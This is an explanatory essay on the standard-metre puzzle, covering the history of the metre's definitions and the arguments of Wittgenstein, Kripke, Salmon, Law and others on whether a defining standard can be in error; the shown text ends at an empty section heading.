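# The standard-metre puzzle and whether a defining standard can be in error

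## What a defining standard is

From 1799 to 1960, a metal bar fixed the length of the metre. The first was a platinum bar in the French national archives. A platinum-iridium bar at Sèvres, just outside Paris, replaced it in 1889. Such a bar is a *defining standard*, the thing people use to define a unit. The standard-metre puzzle is whether the bar can be the wrong length. The best-known version is the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that one can say neither that the standard metre in Paris is one metre long nor that it isn't.

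The obvious answer is that the bar can't be wrong, and a line of arithmetic shows why. Müller (2023), in *The weight of Wittgenstein's standard metre*, spells out the idea behind it: to call a room five metres long is only to say that it is five times the length of the bar. So

length in metres = (length of the object) ÷ (length of the bar)

When the bar is measured against itself, the formula gives 1, whatever happens to the bar. Müller imagines it falling off a table and bending, so that any onlooker would say it is 0.1% shorter. By the formula, the bar is still exactly one metre long, but the two-metre pipe in the hardware store is now about 2.002 metres long, and the speed of sound and the distance from London to New York have also increased.

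Yet nineteenth-century astronomers complained that the first bar was too short, and twentieth-century metrologists (scientists who study measurement) reported that the second had shrunk. Either these experts were confused, or the claim that a bar defines the metre rules out fewer kinds of error than it seems to.

### Units, definitions and realisations

A unit is an agreed amount of a quantity, used to measure other amounts of that quantity. The metre is a length, and "five metres" combines a number with that length. The metre's definition specifies which length it is. A *realisation* is a physical object or procedure that puts the definition into practice, always with some uncertainty. A *prototype* is a single manufactured object that serves as a defining standard. A *copy* is an object matched to the prototype so that laboratories in other countries can measure with it.

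Physicists used to treat a unit and its standard as the same thing. Krystek (2021), in *James Clerk Maxwell on quantities and units*, argues that for Maxwell and his contemporaries a unit was an artefact. Maxwell, for example, identified the British foot with a third of a yard bar in the Exchequer. Krystek also quotes the physicist de Boer, who complained that many scientists still say "unit" when they mean a standard for a unit. The distinction matters only when someone asks whether a standard, such as the metre bar, could be wrong. That question hardly makes sense if the metre is the bar, but it is at least meaningful if the metre is a length that people use the bar to specify, because the bar's length can change.

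Five definitions have followed one another:

| From | What defined the metre | Why people gave it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1791 | One ten-millionth of the distance from pole to equator | Nobody wanted to repeat the survey |
| 1799 | The platinum bar in the Archives, end to end | Among other reasons, the ends wore down with use |
| 1889 | The distance between two lines on the platinum-iridium prototype | Not accurate enough for metrology |
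| 1960 | 1,650,763.73 wavelengths of a particular light from krypton-86 atoms | Laboratories could not realise it precisely enough |
| 1983 | The distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second | Still in force, with new wording since 2019 |

The last three come from the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM, from its French initials), which rules on units under an international treaty. The newest definition is easy to tell apart from its realisation. After tying the metre to the speed of light, the CGPM (1983) passed a second resolution asking for instructions on how to realise the definition in practice. Only the realisation, such as a laser on a bench, has a margin of error.

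With a prototype, the same object defines the unit and realises it, which gives rise to the puzzle. But the official wording defined the metre by the bar only under stated conditions. In 1889 the CGPM specified the prototype "at the temperature of melting ice". The CGPM (1927) added standard atmospheric pressure and two supporting cylinders 571 mm apart. A warm bar, or one sagging on badly placed supports, was therefore not a metre long even while the bar defined the metre. The puzzle arises only for the bar under the specified conditions.

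An object can also stop being a defining standard. The 1889 prototype stopped defining the metre in 1960, so anyone with access and a good interferometer can now measure its length, as they could with any other object. According to BIPM's *metre*, a short official history from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, the bureau still keeps the prototype under the conditions specified in 1889.

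### The bar that came out short

In 1791 the French Academy of Sciences chose to define the metre as one ten-millionth of the quarter meridian, the line from the pole to the equator, partly because a measure taken from the Earth would belong to no nation. The astronomers Jean-Baptiste Delambre and Pierre Méchain surveyed the stretch of meridian between Dunkirk and Barcelona from 1792 to 1798. That is only about a tenth of the quarter meridian, so a commission had to scale the result up, which required knowing how flat the Earth is at the poles. The commission estimated the flattening by comparing the French survey with an older one from Peru. *Ellipsoids and Tables*, by de Vanssay de Blavous, gives the figure it adopted as about one part in 334. The commission calculated the metre as 443.296 lines (a line was an old French unit of a little over 2 mm), and the instrument maker Étienne Lenoir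 made a platinum bar of that length.

On this scheme the Earth was the defining standard and the bar a realisation of it, and a realisation can simply be wrong. This one was. Moritz, in *Geodetic Reference System 1980*, sets out the model of the Earth that the international union of geodesists adopted in 1979. In that model the quarter meridian is 10,001,965.7 metres long. One ten-millionth of it is 1.000197 metres, so the bar was too short by 0.197 mm. (The comparison assumes that the modern metre is as long as the metre of 1799, to well within a fifth of a millimetre. Each later definition was a deliberate match to the one before, so this is a safe assumption.)

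*On the Measurability of Measurement Standards* (Maguire and Maguire, 2018) wrongly gives the quarter meridian as 10,019 km, which would make the bar nearly 2 mm short, ten times the real shortfall. The error fairly clearly comes from using a quarter of the equator, which is 10,018.8 km with Moritz's equatorial radius of 6,378,137 metres. The paper's philosophical argument doesn't depend on this figure.

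The cause of the shortfall is less clear than popular accounts suggest. NIST, the American standards institute, blames errors in calculating the Earth's curvature. If that means the flattening, it can't be the main cause, because the surveyed arc was roughly centred on latitude 45°, where the flattening hardly affects the result. The shortfall is two kilometres, but using the modern value for the flattening (one part in 298) in the commission's calculation changes its quarter meridian by only about 200 metres, and in the wrong direction.

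The 0.2 mm discrepancy later stopped counting as an error, although nobody had lengthened the bar or obtained a measurement of the Earth that agreed with it. According to Maguire and Maguire, checking a bar against the Earth was so impractical that people checked bars against other bars, and the meridian definition became irrelevant. Geodesists' results reflect the change. The table that de Vanssay de Blavous compiled gives the quarter meridian as 10,000,856 metres in Bessel's 1841 work and 10,001,869 metres in Clarke's 1880 work. If a metre is one ten-millionth of the quarter meridian, the quarter meridian is 10,000,000 metres long by definition. Bessel and Clarke could only get other numbers by treating the bar as the standard and measuring the Earth against it.

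In *The Yard, Pendulum, and Metre*, an essay he finished in 1863, the astronomer John Herschel still judged the bar by its original purpose. He called it "too short by a sensible and measurable quantity" and thought the fault was easy to correct. He used a correction of one part in 8,194, or about 0.12 mm.

The CGPM could have corrected the metre in 1889, when it adopted a new bar. Clarke's figure, then nine years old, was close to the modern one, and the bar makers were skilled enough, since their national copies agreed with the new prototype to within 0.01 mm, a twentieth of the shortfall. But the CGPM kept the length of the old bar instead of correcting it to fit the Earth, and one of its grounds for choosing the new prototype was that it equalled the metre of the Archives in length. Later redefinitions also preserved the metre's length. *The Mis-measure Of All Things*, in Invention &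 Technology, explains that changing it would have thrown trade and science into chaos.

The bar of 1799 did not match one ten-millionth of the quarter meridian, and no later decision can change that. Whether it was a metre long depends on which definition is in force. It was 0.9998 metres long under the first definition, based on the meridian, but one metre long under the second, based on the bar, which makes the quarter meridian slightly longer than the ten million metres the Academy had planned.

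### Three charges against a standard

Herschel's complaint made sense because he could compare the bar with something other than itself. Such a thing is a *comparator*, which can be a copy, another instrument, a physical law or, in Herschel's case, the Earth. Nobody who found fault with a metre bar was claiming that its length divided by itself was something other than 1. But "faulty" can mean at least three different things, and a standard can be faulty in any one of these senses without being faulty in the others.

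*Error at adoption* is a mismatch between a standard and what it was meant to embody that exists from the day the standard is chosen. The 1799 bar, for example, would have been 0.2 mm short of its target even if the bar had never physically changed. The mismatch did not make it a bad standard for everyday use, since a draper doesn't need to know the distance to the North Pole to check whether two bolts of cloth are the same length.

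*Drift* is a change in the standard itself after its adoption. The second bar is an example. In 1889 it matched its target, the Archives metre, as far as anyone could tell. Müller reports that later comparisons with its official copies showed that it had shrunk by 0.5 micrometres, about a four-hundredth of the meridian error. (Drift gave metrologists more trouble with the cylinder that defined the kilogram.) The bar remained a good standard for nearly every purpose, so drift need not make a standard useless, but the shrinkage did matter for the most precise work. Müller considers it important in the move to an atomic definition, although the CGPM (1960) cited only inadequate accuracy and the wish for a "natural and indestructible" standard.

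If the bar shrinks, whether the metre shrinks too depends on how one reads the definition. An *undated definition* ties the metre to whatever length the bar has when someone consults it, so the two shrink together. A *dated definition* ties the metre to the bar's length at one stated time, so the bar can later become shorter than a metre. The 1889 declaration that the prototype "shall henceforth represent" the unit sounds undated, but metrologists who reported the shrinkage plainly treated the bar's present length as open to question.

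A standard is *unfit for purpose* when it fails to do what people keep a standard for. The krypton definition of the metre shows that this can happen without error or drift. Krypton atoms don't wear down, and nobody alleged that the wavelength had changed or that the 1960 figure had missed its target. The CGPM (1975) already accepted that laser light was more precise and reproducible than light from krypton lamps, but judged it too early for a change. The CGPM (1983) replaced the krypton definition because that definition no longer allowed a precise enough realisation for every need. It also found that the new definition, based on the speed of light, would not appreciably change the unit, given that the best realisations of the krypton metre were uncertain by four parts in a billion, or 4 nanometres in a metre.

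Of the three charges, unfitness is the hardest to answer for anyone who thinks a defining standard is beyond criticism, because it requires neither an original target nor a change in the standard. Maguire and Maguire imagine a dictator who decrees that the length of his beard shall be the unit of length. The beard can't be in error at adoption, because the decree had no other target, but bridges still fall down and ships still sink. Maguire and Maguire conclude that people expect a length standard to give stable comparisons that let them predict what will fit and what will hold, and that a decree can't cancel this expectation. This seems right, but although unfitness is a reason to replace the beard, it doesn't show that the beard's length was ever anything other than one unit.

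A similar puzzle arises in artificial intelligence research, where researchers often call a system "aligned" when it acts in agreement with human values. If that is what the word means, human values seem unable to be misaligned, just as the bar seems unable to be anything but a metre long, since testing either would mean comparing the standard with itself.

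## Wittgenstein on measuring the standard by itself

Wittgenstein's remark about the metre bar comes in §50 of *Philosophical Investigations*, where he uses the bar as an analogy while attacking a theory of names he had once held.

### Elements, squares and sepia

In §46 Wittgenstein quotes Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Socrates reports a theory he has heard from others. According to the theory, everything consists of primary elements. People can describe a compound thing by combining the names of its elements, but an element has no parts, so they can only name it. They can't even say that it exists or that it doesn't. Wittgenstein adds that Bertrand Russell's "individuals" and the "objects" of his own first book, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, were such elements.

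A puzzle about names made the theory attractive. The sentence "Nothung has a sharp blade" (Nothung is a sword in Wagner's *Ring*) still makes sense after the sword is smashed. But if the meaning of a name is the thing it names, "Nothung" should have lost its meaning when the sword broke. One solution is to deny that "Nothung" is a genuine name and to count only the names of simple things as genuine, since simple things have no parts and so can't be broken up. Wittgenstein instead rejects the assumption that a name's meaning is the thing it names. He points out in §40 that when a man dies, the bearer of his name dies but the meaning of the name doesn't. If the meaning died too, it would make no sense to say that he is dead.

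He then describes a toy language for which the theory is true. Its words are "R", "G", "W" and "B", for red, green, white and black squares, and a sentence is a string of these words that describes a grid row by row. "RRBGGGRWW" describes a three-by-three grid with two red squares and a black one in the top row, three green ones in the middle, and a red one and two white ones at the bottom. The elements are the coloured squares. Speakers of this language can describe any grid, but they have no sentence for "red exists".

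In §50 Wittgenstein asks what it means that nobody can attribute existence or non-existence to an element. One answer he considers is that nobody could have named the element if it didn't exist. He compares this with the metre bar, of which one can say neither that it is a metre long nor that it isn't. He explains this by the bar's "peculiar role" in the game of measuring with a metre-rule, not by anything odd about the metal.

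In a second example, he supposes that people also keep colour samples in Paris, and define "sepia" as the colour of a sample sealed there in an airtight container. It would then make no sense to say that this sample is sepia, or that it isn't. Wittgenstein calls the sample a means of representation, not something represented. People use it to describe the colours of other things, and while they use it in that way they are not describing the sample. The same goes for a red square used to explain the word "R". Wittgenstein thinks the square has to exist only in the sense that people couldn't use it in their game if it didn't.

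An object can lose such a role, as the first metre bar did when a new bar replaced it in 1889. Maguire and Maguire joke that the old bar then "began to fluctuate in length". Müller points out that when Wittgenstein was writing, in the 1930s and 1940s, the bar at Sèvres defined the metre and the bar in Paris was already a museum piece. Taken literally, then, the standard metre in Paris was something anyone could have measured.

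### Comparing the bar with itself

Philosophers have drawn an argument from the passage that doesn't depend on the theory of elements. Müller supplies its premise, and the rest follows in a few steps:

1. "This is x metres long" means "this is x times as long as that bar".
2. So "the bar is one metre long" means "the bar is as long as the bar".
3. Nobody could find this to be false. If someone heats the bar, bends it or saws a piece off, it is still as long as itself.
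4. A sentence states a length only if a measurement could have gone against it.
5. So "the bar is one metre long" doesn't state a length, and neither does "the bar is not one metre long".

Step 1 defines the metre without specifying a time, and the argument depends on this. If the metre were defined as the bar's length at a particular time, someone could later heat the bar and truly call it longer than a metre.

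Step 4 makes the conclusion surprising. Without it, the argument shows only that the bar is trivially one metre long, as most people would have said anyway. Müller mentions one possible source for the step, the idea in Wittgenstein's early work, called bipolarity, that a sentence has content only if it could be true and could also be false. This idea won't persuade anyone who thinks that "seven is seven" is simply true, even though it could not be false.

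*Who Is Afraid of Truth Gaps?* (Mácha 2024) distinguishes sentences that report the result of a measurement from sentences that lay down how to measure. A teacher who holds up the bar and says "this is one metre" is explaining the unit, which is legitimate. If the same words are meant as a finding, they report a measurement that nobody has made, and on Mácha's reading the sentence then has no truth value. Its negation has none either, because the negation of nonsense is also nonsense, a point for which Mácha cites Jacquette's *Measure for Measure?* (2010). This would explain why Wittgenstein writes "neither ... nor" instead of calling the sentence a trivial truth.

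Later in the *Investigations*, in §279, Wittgenstein imagines a man who says "But I know how tall I am!" and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it. According to the editors' introduction to *Engaging Kripke with Wittgenstein* (2024), the philosopher Cora Diamond thinks that calling the standard metre one metre long is like this. The gesture looks like a comparison, but the man's hand would be on top of his head whatever his height. The introduction also summarises a shorter argument by Alexandre Machado from two premises: anything with a length in the metric system is comparable with the standard metre, and the standard metre is not comparable with itself.

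W. J. Pollock defended Wittgenstein in 2004 by appealing to what measuring is. His opponents included the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who thought that having no length in metres would be a very extraordinary property for a stick. In Maguire and Maguire's account of the defence, Pollock's chief example of the confusion he wanted to clear up was the philosopher Nathan Salmon's worry that measuring a table with a stick gives only the ratio of the two lengths, so no one can know the table's length without first knowing the stick's. Pollock replied that the ratio is all there is to know. People can already see how long the table is, he argued, and when they ask for its length they want to know how it compares with other things. For that they need a standard, which they may choose as they like. In his view, "how long is the standard metre?" is not a proper question, because it applies a criterion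 to itself, and "one metre long" is only a label for the bar. Avital's *The standard metre in Paris* (2008) also takes the arbitrary choice of an object of comparison to be the general lesson of Wittgenstein's example.

Pollock seems right about ratios, but that doesn't fully establish his conclusion. The bar does have a ratio to itself, which is 1. And applying a criterion to itself isn't always nonsense. A reader can use a dictionary's entry for "dictionary" to check the spelling on its cover, which might contain a misprint. This works because the entry and the cover are two different things. With the bar there is only one length, so no mismatch could turn up. That makes the comparison empty, as Pollock concludes, but whether to call an empty comparison "true" or "neither true nor false" looks to me like a choice about words.

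Yuval Dolev objected in 2007 that Pollock and Kripke had both ignored context. He argued that a person can sometimes meaningfully assert that the bar is one metre long, without contradicting what Wittgenstein saw. Suppose a carpenter who has to make a case for the 1799 bar asks how long it is, hears "one metre", and checks with a tape. The answer is informative, and the tape could have proved it wrong, but here the measure is the tape, not the bar. In a line Mácha quotes from *Philosophical Grammar*, Wittgenstein allows that people can describe the object that serves as their standard, but only if it "ceases to be a paradigm". Similarly, someone with a foot rule can measure the bar in feet and find that its length has changed.

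"Ceases to be a paradigm" has to mean that the bar isn't the measure in a particular comparison. It can't mean that the bar loses its legal status, since metrologists compared the Sèvres bar with its copies while it still defined the metre. Read this way, Wittgenstein's remark is easy to defend, but it covers much less than it first appears to, because it applies to the bar only when the bar is being used as the measure.

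### Whether Wittgenstein asserts the claim

Most commentators assume that Wittgenstein believed what he wrote about the bar. Heather Gert denied this in 2002 and later wrote an essay on the subject, *Knowing that the standard metre is one metre long* (2010). Müller agrees with her that Wittgenstein doesn't affirm the claim.

Their case starts from the surrounding remarks. Wittgenstein introduces the bar as a parallel to the claim that nobody can attribute existence to an element, which is part of the theory he is criticising. In §49 he has just discussed the related idea that people can name an element but not describe it. He points out that if a grid consists of a single red square, "R" is a complete description of it, so an element's name can also describe it. If the parallel holds, "one metre long" can describe the metre bar.

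Müller adds evidence from the rest of Wittgenstein's work. The standard metre appears nowhere else in the *Investigations*. In the next remark, §51, Wittgenstein urges philosophers to look closely at the details of what goes on, yet he gives no details of how people used the bar, even though he had trained as an engineer. Müller also went through the unpublished manuscripts and found several mentions of the standard metre but no endorsement of the claim. The only passage that seems to endorse it comes from students' notes of Wittgenstein's 1939 lectures.

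On the other side, Müller lists Jacquette among those who contradict Gert, and the wording of §50 gives them some support. After the sentence about the bar, Wittgenstein adds in the German that "we" have of course not ascribed any strange property to it. Müller reads this as a rebuttal of the claim about the bar, but it reads more naturally as Wittgenstein explaining his own claim and guarding against a misunderstanding of it. The sepia example is even harder to read as somebody else's view, because Wittgenstein sets up the definition himself and then draws the consequence.

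Wittgenstein probably did assert the claim, but about a simplified game in which one object is the only measure. Müller provides good evidence that Wittgenstein wasn't making a claim about the work of the bureau at Sèvres. Pollock and others have defended the claim in earnest, so it needs testing whether or not Wittgenstein believed it.

### The bent bar

Müller tests step 1 with the case of the bar bending in a fall, after which everything else counts as 0.1% longer. London and New York, about 5,570 km apart, are then about 5.6 km further apart, and Müller wonders whether the airline will award more miles for the flight. The yellow line in sodium's spectrum has shifted. The pipe from the hardware store still fits in the car, but only because the car has grown too.

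Nobody would describe the accident in this way, and Müller concludes that step 1 is false of the metric system. The makers of the first metre had prepared for accidents by making, at great expense, three platinum copies of the 1799 platinum bar and many more in other materials, so that people could compare the bars with one another. Müller argues that this whole network of objects and the methods for comparing them fixed lengths in practice. The prototype itself seldom left storage. According to Maguire and Maguire, the national bars were compared with it only once, in a process that lasted from 1921 to 1936.

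A defender of step 1 might try to repair it by defining the metre as the length of the bar *when straight*. Müller replies in a footnote that the law contained no such clause, and that a bar can shrink without bending, so the defender would have to keep adding clauses. (The CGPM's conditions on temperature and supports were a start on such a list.) The last clause would have to rule out any change of length. Müller objects that this is inadmissible because, if the bar is the only standard, nobody can tell whether its length has changed.

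This is very close to what Wittgenstein's defenders were saying. Suppose someone measures a thousand objects with the bar before and after the fall, and every reading goes up by 0.1%. The readings alone can't show whether the bar has shrunk or all the objects have grown. A sensible person blames the bar, because the fall would explain a bent bar, and nothing known would stretch a pipe, a car and the Atlantic by the same fraction at the same moment. That reasoning is sound, but it relies on the other objects and on some knowledge of how things behave, since the bar measured by itself reads 1 both before and after the fall.

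Müller also describes a practice in which something like step 1 would be true. Members of a cult have to wear sepia bracelets, and "sepia" means whatever colour a certain prototype has. When the prototype fades, the members are dismayed to find that their bracelets are no longer sepia, and they all buy new ones. An outsider would say that the prototype had changed colour, but the members have no use for that thought, since they only want their bracelets to match it. So the bent bar shows that metric measurement didn't work like the cult's practice, but not that the standard could be wrong in such a practice.

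### The beard

Maguire and Maguire argue against Pollock's view that the choice of a standard is arbitrary. If a standard only had to mark out a unit, they say, any object would do as well as the bar once it had been measured. A wooden stick marked with the bar's length would do, and so would a desk, which by Pollock's reasoning would then have no measurable length either. But in practice people don't treat sticks and desks as equal to the prototype. Its makers chose an alloy of 90% platinum and 10% iridium because it is much harder than pure platinum, and gave the bar an X-shaped profile to reduce the effects of twisting. They wanted a bar whose length would stay the same, unlike that of the dictator's beard.

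Pollock has an answer to part of this. He wrote that "only practical considerations" stop people from using anything as a standard, and he can count the collapse of bridges as a practical consideration. But he makes it sound like a side issue. Law (2005), in *Systems of Measurement*, separates two jobs a sample can do: defining a word, and serving as the thing people compare other things with. An object that keeps changing colour unpredictably can do the first job, if someone points to it at the right moment and says "that's red", but it is useless for the second. The beard could likewise fix a unit on the morning of the decree, but it couldn't serve as a measure for long. Law thinks §50 is mostly about the second job, since Wittgenstein mentions the bar's role in *measuring*. If so, stability matters to the role Wittgenstein was describing. He may have put his sepia sample in an airtight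 container for a reason, since there would be little point in sealing it if nobody could make sense of its changing colour.

A few remarks later, in §56 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein allows that people who work with a sample sometimes say it has changed colour, and that they judge this by memory. But he doesn't make memory the final authority. If a chemical reaction that always produces a certain colour seems to produce a brighter one today, a person might well conclude that the colour is the same as yesterday and that his impression is wrong. So Wittgenstein accepts that people can find fault with a sample when they have something else to go by, and which of the two they trust depends on the case.

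Maguire and Maguire draw the stronger conclusion that the bar has a measurable length and Wittgenstein must be mistaken. They argue that people keep a standard for its stability, so someone could always find a more stable one and use it to measure the old one. They point out that in 1960 the CGPM found the prototype not accurate enough for the needs of the time, and ask how anyone could have found its accuracy lacking if it was really the foundation of measurement.

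Their argument refutes the idea that a defining standard is beyond criticism, and that one choice of standard is as good as another. It doesn't refute the narrow reading of Wittgenstein's remark, because a person who measures the old bar with something better is no longer using the old bar as the measure. Maguire and Maguire could reply that the unit stays the same, so we can use the new standard to determine whether the old bar is one metre long. But this reply is hard to reconcile with their earlier argument that the size of a unit doesn't exist independently of the bar that preserves it. If that is right, a new standard defines a new unit, and the length of the old bar in new metres doesn't settle what it was in old ones. The claim that the bar was never quite a metre long requires a metre that exists independently of the bar.

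Gustafsson (2024), in *The Illusion of Intransitive Measurement*, addresses the worry that Wittgenstein's view can't explain why one standard is better than another, and argues that Diamond's reading leaves room for genuine progress. He starts from the idea that measuring consists of repeated comparisons. This seems promising, because a person who compares things repeatedly will soon notice that some standards give steadier results than others, without ever asking how long a standard is by its own measure.

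Adding more standards doesn't remove the difficulty. Law describes a system in which a unit is the length shared by the majority of a set of measuring sticks. Any one stick can then be too short, and we can detect this by comparing it with the others, much as people found that the Sèvres bar had shrunk by comparing it with its copies. But if most of the sticks shrink together, their shared length is still one unit by the system's definition, and anyone who suspects the shrinkage has to check the sticks against something outside the set.

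## Kripke on defining a unit by a changeable object

In the majority system that Law describes in *Systems of Measurement*, the unit is whatever length most of the sticks have at the moment, so most of them can never be too short. In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures first published in 1972, Kripke instead considers defining one metre as the length of a certain stick, S, at a fixed time, t₀. He argues that S is then one metre long at t₀, that whoever adopts the definition knows this without measuring anything, and that S might still have been some other length.

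Kripke begins with a quick argument against Wittgenstein, asking why stick S isn't one metre long if it is 39.37 inches long. The argument needs a further premise, that a metre is 39.37 inches. Mácha points out that if the two units have separate standards, people can learn this only by measuring one standard against the other. The quick argument doesn't settle much, because S isn't serving as the measure while people are measuring it in inches, and Wittgenstein had no objection to measuring it then.

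Kripke's main argument depends on the distinction between fixing what a word refers to and giving its meaning. *Engaging Kripke with Wittgenstein* notes that he brought up the bar to illustrate this distinction, whereas Wittgenstein was discussing simple elements.

### Fixing a reference

Kripke imagines someone who sees a bright body, the planet Venus, in the evening sky and names it "Hesperus". The person uses its position to pick it out, but "Hesperus" doesn't mean "the body in that position". If a comet had hit Venus earlier, Venus might have been somewhere else that evening, and we would then say that Hesperus was somewhere else, not that Hesperus wasn't Hesperus. Using a description to settle what a word refers to, without making the description its meaning, is *reference-fixing*. Someone could instead make "Hesperus" an abbreviation for "the body in that position". Then if Mars had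 been there instead of Venus, Mars would have been Hesperus.

A *rigid designator* is an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe. Kripke compares "Nixon" with "the US President in 1970", which both pick out the same man. Hubert Humphrey, who lost the 1968 election to Nixon, could have been the President in 1970, but nobody other than Nixon could have been Nixon. So the name is rigid and the description isn't. Kripke adds that when we ask what might have happened to Nixon, we stipulate that we are talking about him, so we don't have to search the imagined situation for somebody who resembles him.

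Nixon's parents could have given him another name, but that doesn't affect the claim, which is about the name as we use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* explains that people in an imagined situation may have their own names for things, but we describe their situation using our own names.

### Heating the stick

Kripke thinks "one metre" works like "Hesperus". A person wants to mark out a certain length, and does so using the fact that a stick S happens to have that length at a time t₀. Somebody else could mark out the same length with a different stick. "One metre" rigidly designates the length, while "the length of S at t₀" is not rigid, since S might have been longer or shorter at t₀.

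If someone had heated S just before t₀, it would have expanded, as any other stick of the same size and material would have. Being chosen as the standard doesn't change how S responds to heat. A platinum bar a metre long grows by about 0.09 mm when its temperature rises by ten degrees. Our word "metre" refers to the length S actually had, so we say that S, if heated by that amount, would have been about 1.00009 metres long. The heat would have changed the length of S, but not the length we call a metre. If people in that situation had then defined "metre" with their warm stick, they would have been right to say "S is one metre long", but they would have been referring to a slightly greater length than we do.

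Law writes out the two ways of reading a definition by the bar. Let L(x, t, w) be the length of an object x at time t in a possible situation w, and let @ be the actual situation. Then x is one metre long at t in w if and only if

- L(x, t, w) = L(S, t, w), on the reading he attributes to Wittgenstein
- L(x, t, w) = L(S, t₀, @), on Kripke's reading

If x is S itself, the first equation holds at every time and in every situation, so S is always one metre long. The second holds for S at t₀ in the actual situation, but it can fail at another time or in another situation. Mácha regards both as legitimate ways to define a unit. If he is right, Wittgenstein and Kripke were mostly talking about different definitions.

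Kripke's equation differs from the other one in two ways. Replacing *t* with t₀ dates the definition, so that S can later become longer or shorter than a metre. Replacing *w* with @ makes "one metre" rigid, so that S might have been longer or shorter at t₀ itself. A definition could include either change without the other. The flame argument is about what might have been, so it supports only the change from *w* to @. Kripke stipulates the date. But the date matters more to anyone who suspects that a standard is faulty, because a bar needs correcting only for what has actually happened to it.

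### A ruler made of smedlium

Law accepts that the metre bar might have been shorter than a metre. He also imagines Martians secretly shaving down all our metre rules. It seems obvious that the rules might now be 0.9 metres long, and that nothing else has grown. But he doubts that these judgements are as strong an objection to Wittgenstein as Kripke supposes, and he invents a material called smedlium to show why.

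In Law's imagined world, all smedlium objects expand and contract together, unpredictably. At one o'clock they are 5% larger than at midday, and at two o'clock they are 10% smaller. Smedlium is the strongest material available, so an engineer builds machines entirely out of it and measures the parts with a smedlium rule, whose length is her unit. This rule suits her better than a more stable one would. If a hole measured half a unit at one o'clock, a lever that measures half a unit at two will fit it, even though the hole has since shrunk.

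The engineer seems to be using an undated definition, since her rule changes length all day and is always one unit long. But suppose a saboteur shaves 10% off the end of it. Law thinks the rule is then 0.9 units long, and the engineer would surely say the same when her levers stopped fitting. On an undated definition, the rule would still be one unit long and every other part in the workshop would have grown. Kripke's explanation doesn't fit the case either, at least not directly, because "one unit" can't rigidly designate a length if an object can go on measuring one unit while its length changes.

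Law's solution makes length relative to a background. The engineer's unit rigidly designates a length relative to the other smedlium objects. The rule keeps that relative length when all the smedlium swells, but loses it when the saboteur shaves the rule. Law thinks the metre probably works the same way, with a different background. Wittgenstein would then be right that something in the metric system stays fixed by definition, but wrong that it is the bar.

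He adds a story about two groups who unknowingly share a stick. Astrophysicists use it at night to calibrate their instruments, and park keepers use it by day to lay out flowerbeds. Each group defines its unit as the length of the stick at t₀. Then the planet and everything on it shrink by 10%. The park keepers can truly say that the stick is still one unit long, because their flowerbeds have shrunk with it, while the astrophysicists can truly say that it is 0.9 units long. So naming an object and a date isn't enough to define a unit. Something must also determine what counts as the same length later, and in this story that is each group's use of the stick.

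Mácha finds the same gap in Kripke's account. If someone fixes the reference of "water" by pointing at a sample, people can use chemistry to determine which later samples are the same stuff. Kripke gives no comparable way to determine which later objects have the length that S had at t₀. Mácha thinks Kripke must be relying on something like absolute space, in which lengths exist independently of any object, and that theory doesn't link lengths to anything people can observe.

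Law's background could fill the gap, though he finds it hard to say what the metre's background is. It can't consist only of the sizes of physical things, because everything in the universe might shrink. People would even notice this if the laws of nature stayed the same, since many processes would take less time and their bodies would seem stronger. Law therefore suggests that the background includes the laws of nature. This is the most promising answer, because people can use a physical law, such as one about the speed of light, to compare lengths at different times without relying on any particular stick.

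### What the definer knows

Kripke also claims that people can know some *contingent* truths *a priori*, which philosophers had commonly assumed was impossible. A truth is contingent if it might have been false, like the truth that Nixon won in 1968. People know something a priori if their knowledge doesn't rest on evidence from experience, as when they know that all bicycles are bicycles. Kripke's example is "S is one metre long at t₀". It is contingent, because S would have had a different length at t₀ if someone had heated it. But a person who has used S to fix the reference of "one metre" knows it "automatically, without further investigation".

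Salmon (1988), in *How to Measure the Standard Metre*, agrees that the sentence is true and contingent but argues that nobody knows it a priori. He names the length of S at t₀ "Leonard". On his theory of what sentences express, "S is one metre long at t₀" is directly about Leonard and states that S has that length. To know this, a person has to look at S or hear its length from someone else. A man who has only heard of S, and imagines it to be as short as a pencil, can still stipulate that "one metre" refers to the length of S at t₀. He then knows that the sentence is true, but he doesn't know, of that length, that S has it.

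Kripke's defenders can reply that the man needs experience only to grasp the thought, just as he needs some experience to learn what a bicycle is. Salmon answers with the case of someone who already knows the length Leonard from a different object and comes to believe by pure reflection that S has this length too. He would be right only by luck. He needs to see S to know that it has this length, so experience also has to justify the belief.

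The philosopher Gareth Evans defended Kripke using the example of "Julius", a name he introduced for whoever invented the zip. Anyone can know without research that if one person invented the zip, Julius did. Salmon replies that this works only if "Julius" is short for "the actual inventor of the zip", and Kripke denied that names are short for descriptions.

Salmon admits that the dispute may be partly verbal, since much depends on exactly what "a priori" means. Either way, the definition guarantees only that a certain sentence is true. The man who has never seen S is badly wrong about how long it is, even though he can't be wrong when he says "S is one metre long at t₀".

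### The caveman's ruler

In Kripke's example, people might already measure length in inches. Salmon imagines a case in which no one yet has a unit of length. A caveman picks a straight, sturdy stick and calls its length "one metre". He scratches marks on it, down to 128ths, and soon every household has a copy.

The caveman knows that the stick is exactly one metre long. Where the metre is the only unit, knowing how many metres long a thing is seems to be the same as knowing how long it is. So he knows exactly how long the stick is just by looking at it. To find out exactly how long his spear is, he has to measure it, and he can't avoid this by declaring the spear a unit as well. But he picked the stick from a pile. If he had chosen a different one, he would have had to measure this one like everything else, and it is hard to see how choosing a stick could make its length so much easier to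 know.

Denying that he knows the stick's length would be worse, because he could then never find out how long anything is. Measuring gives him only the ratio of a thing's length to the stick's.

Salmon argues that what counts as "knowing how long" something is depends on what the person asking wants. In the caveman's practice, it means knowing a thing's ratio to the stick, and he can tell that the stick's own ratio is 1 without comparing it with anything. Someone who asks how long the stick *really* is wants a comparison with a higher standard, and the caveman has none. This is close to Pollock's view that the ratio is all there is to know, although Pollock was arguing against Salmon. It also gives Salmon a reason not to say that the standard metre is one metre long. The statement is trivially true, but it invites people to demand a higher standard. Salmon doesn't claim that this was Wittgenstein's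 reason.

Salmon assumes that the stick keeps its length, and the puzzle doesn't depend on its changing. He notes that if its length does change, the tribe can check the stick against one of the copies, provided they have reason to think that the copy hasn't changed too.

### The ceremony of June 1799

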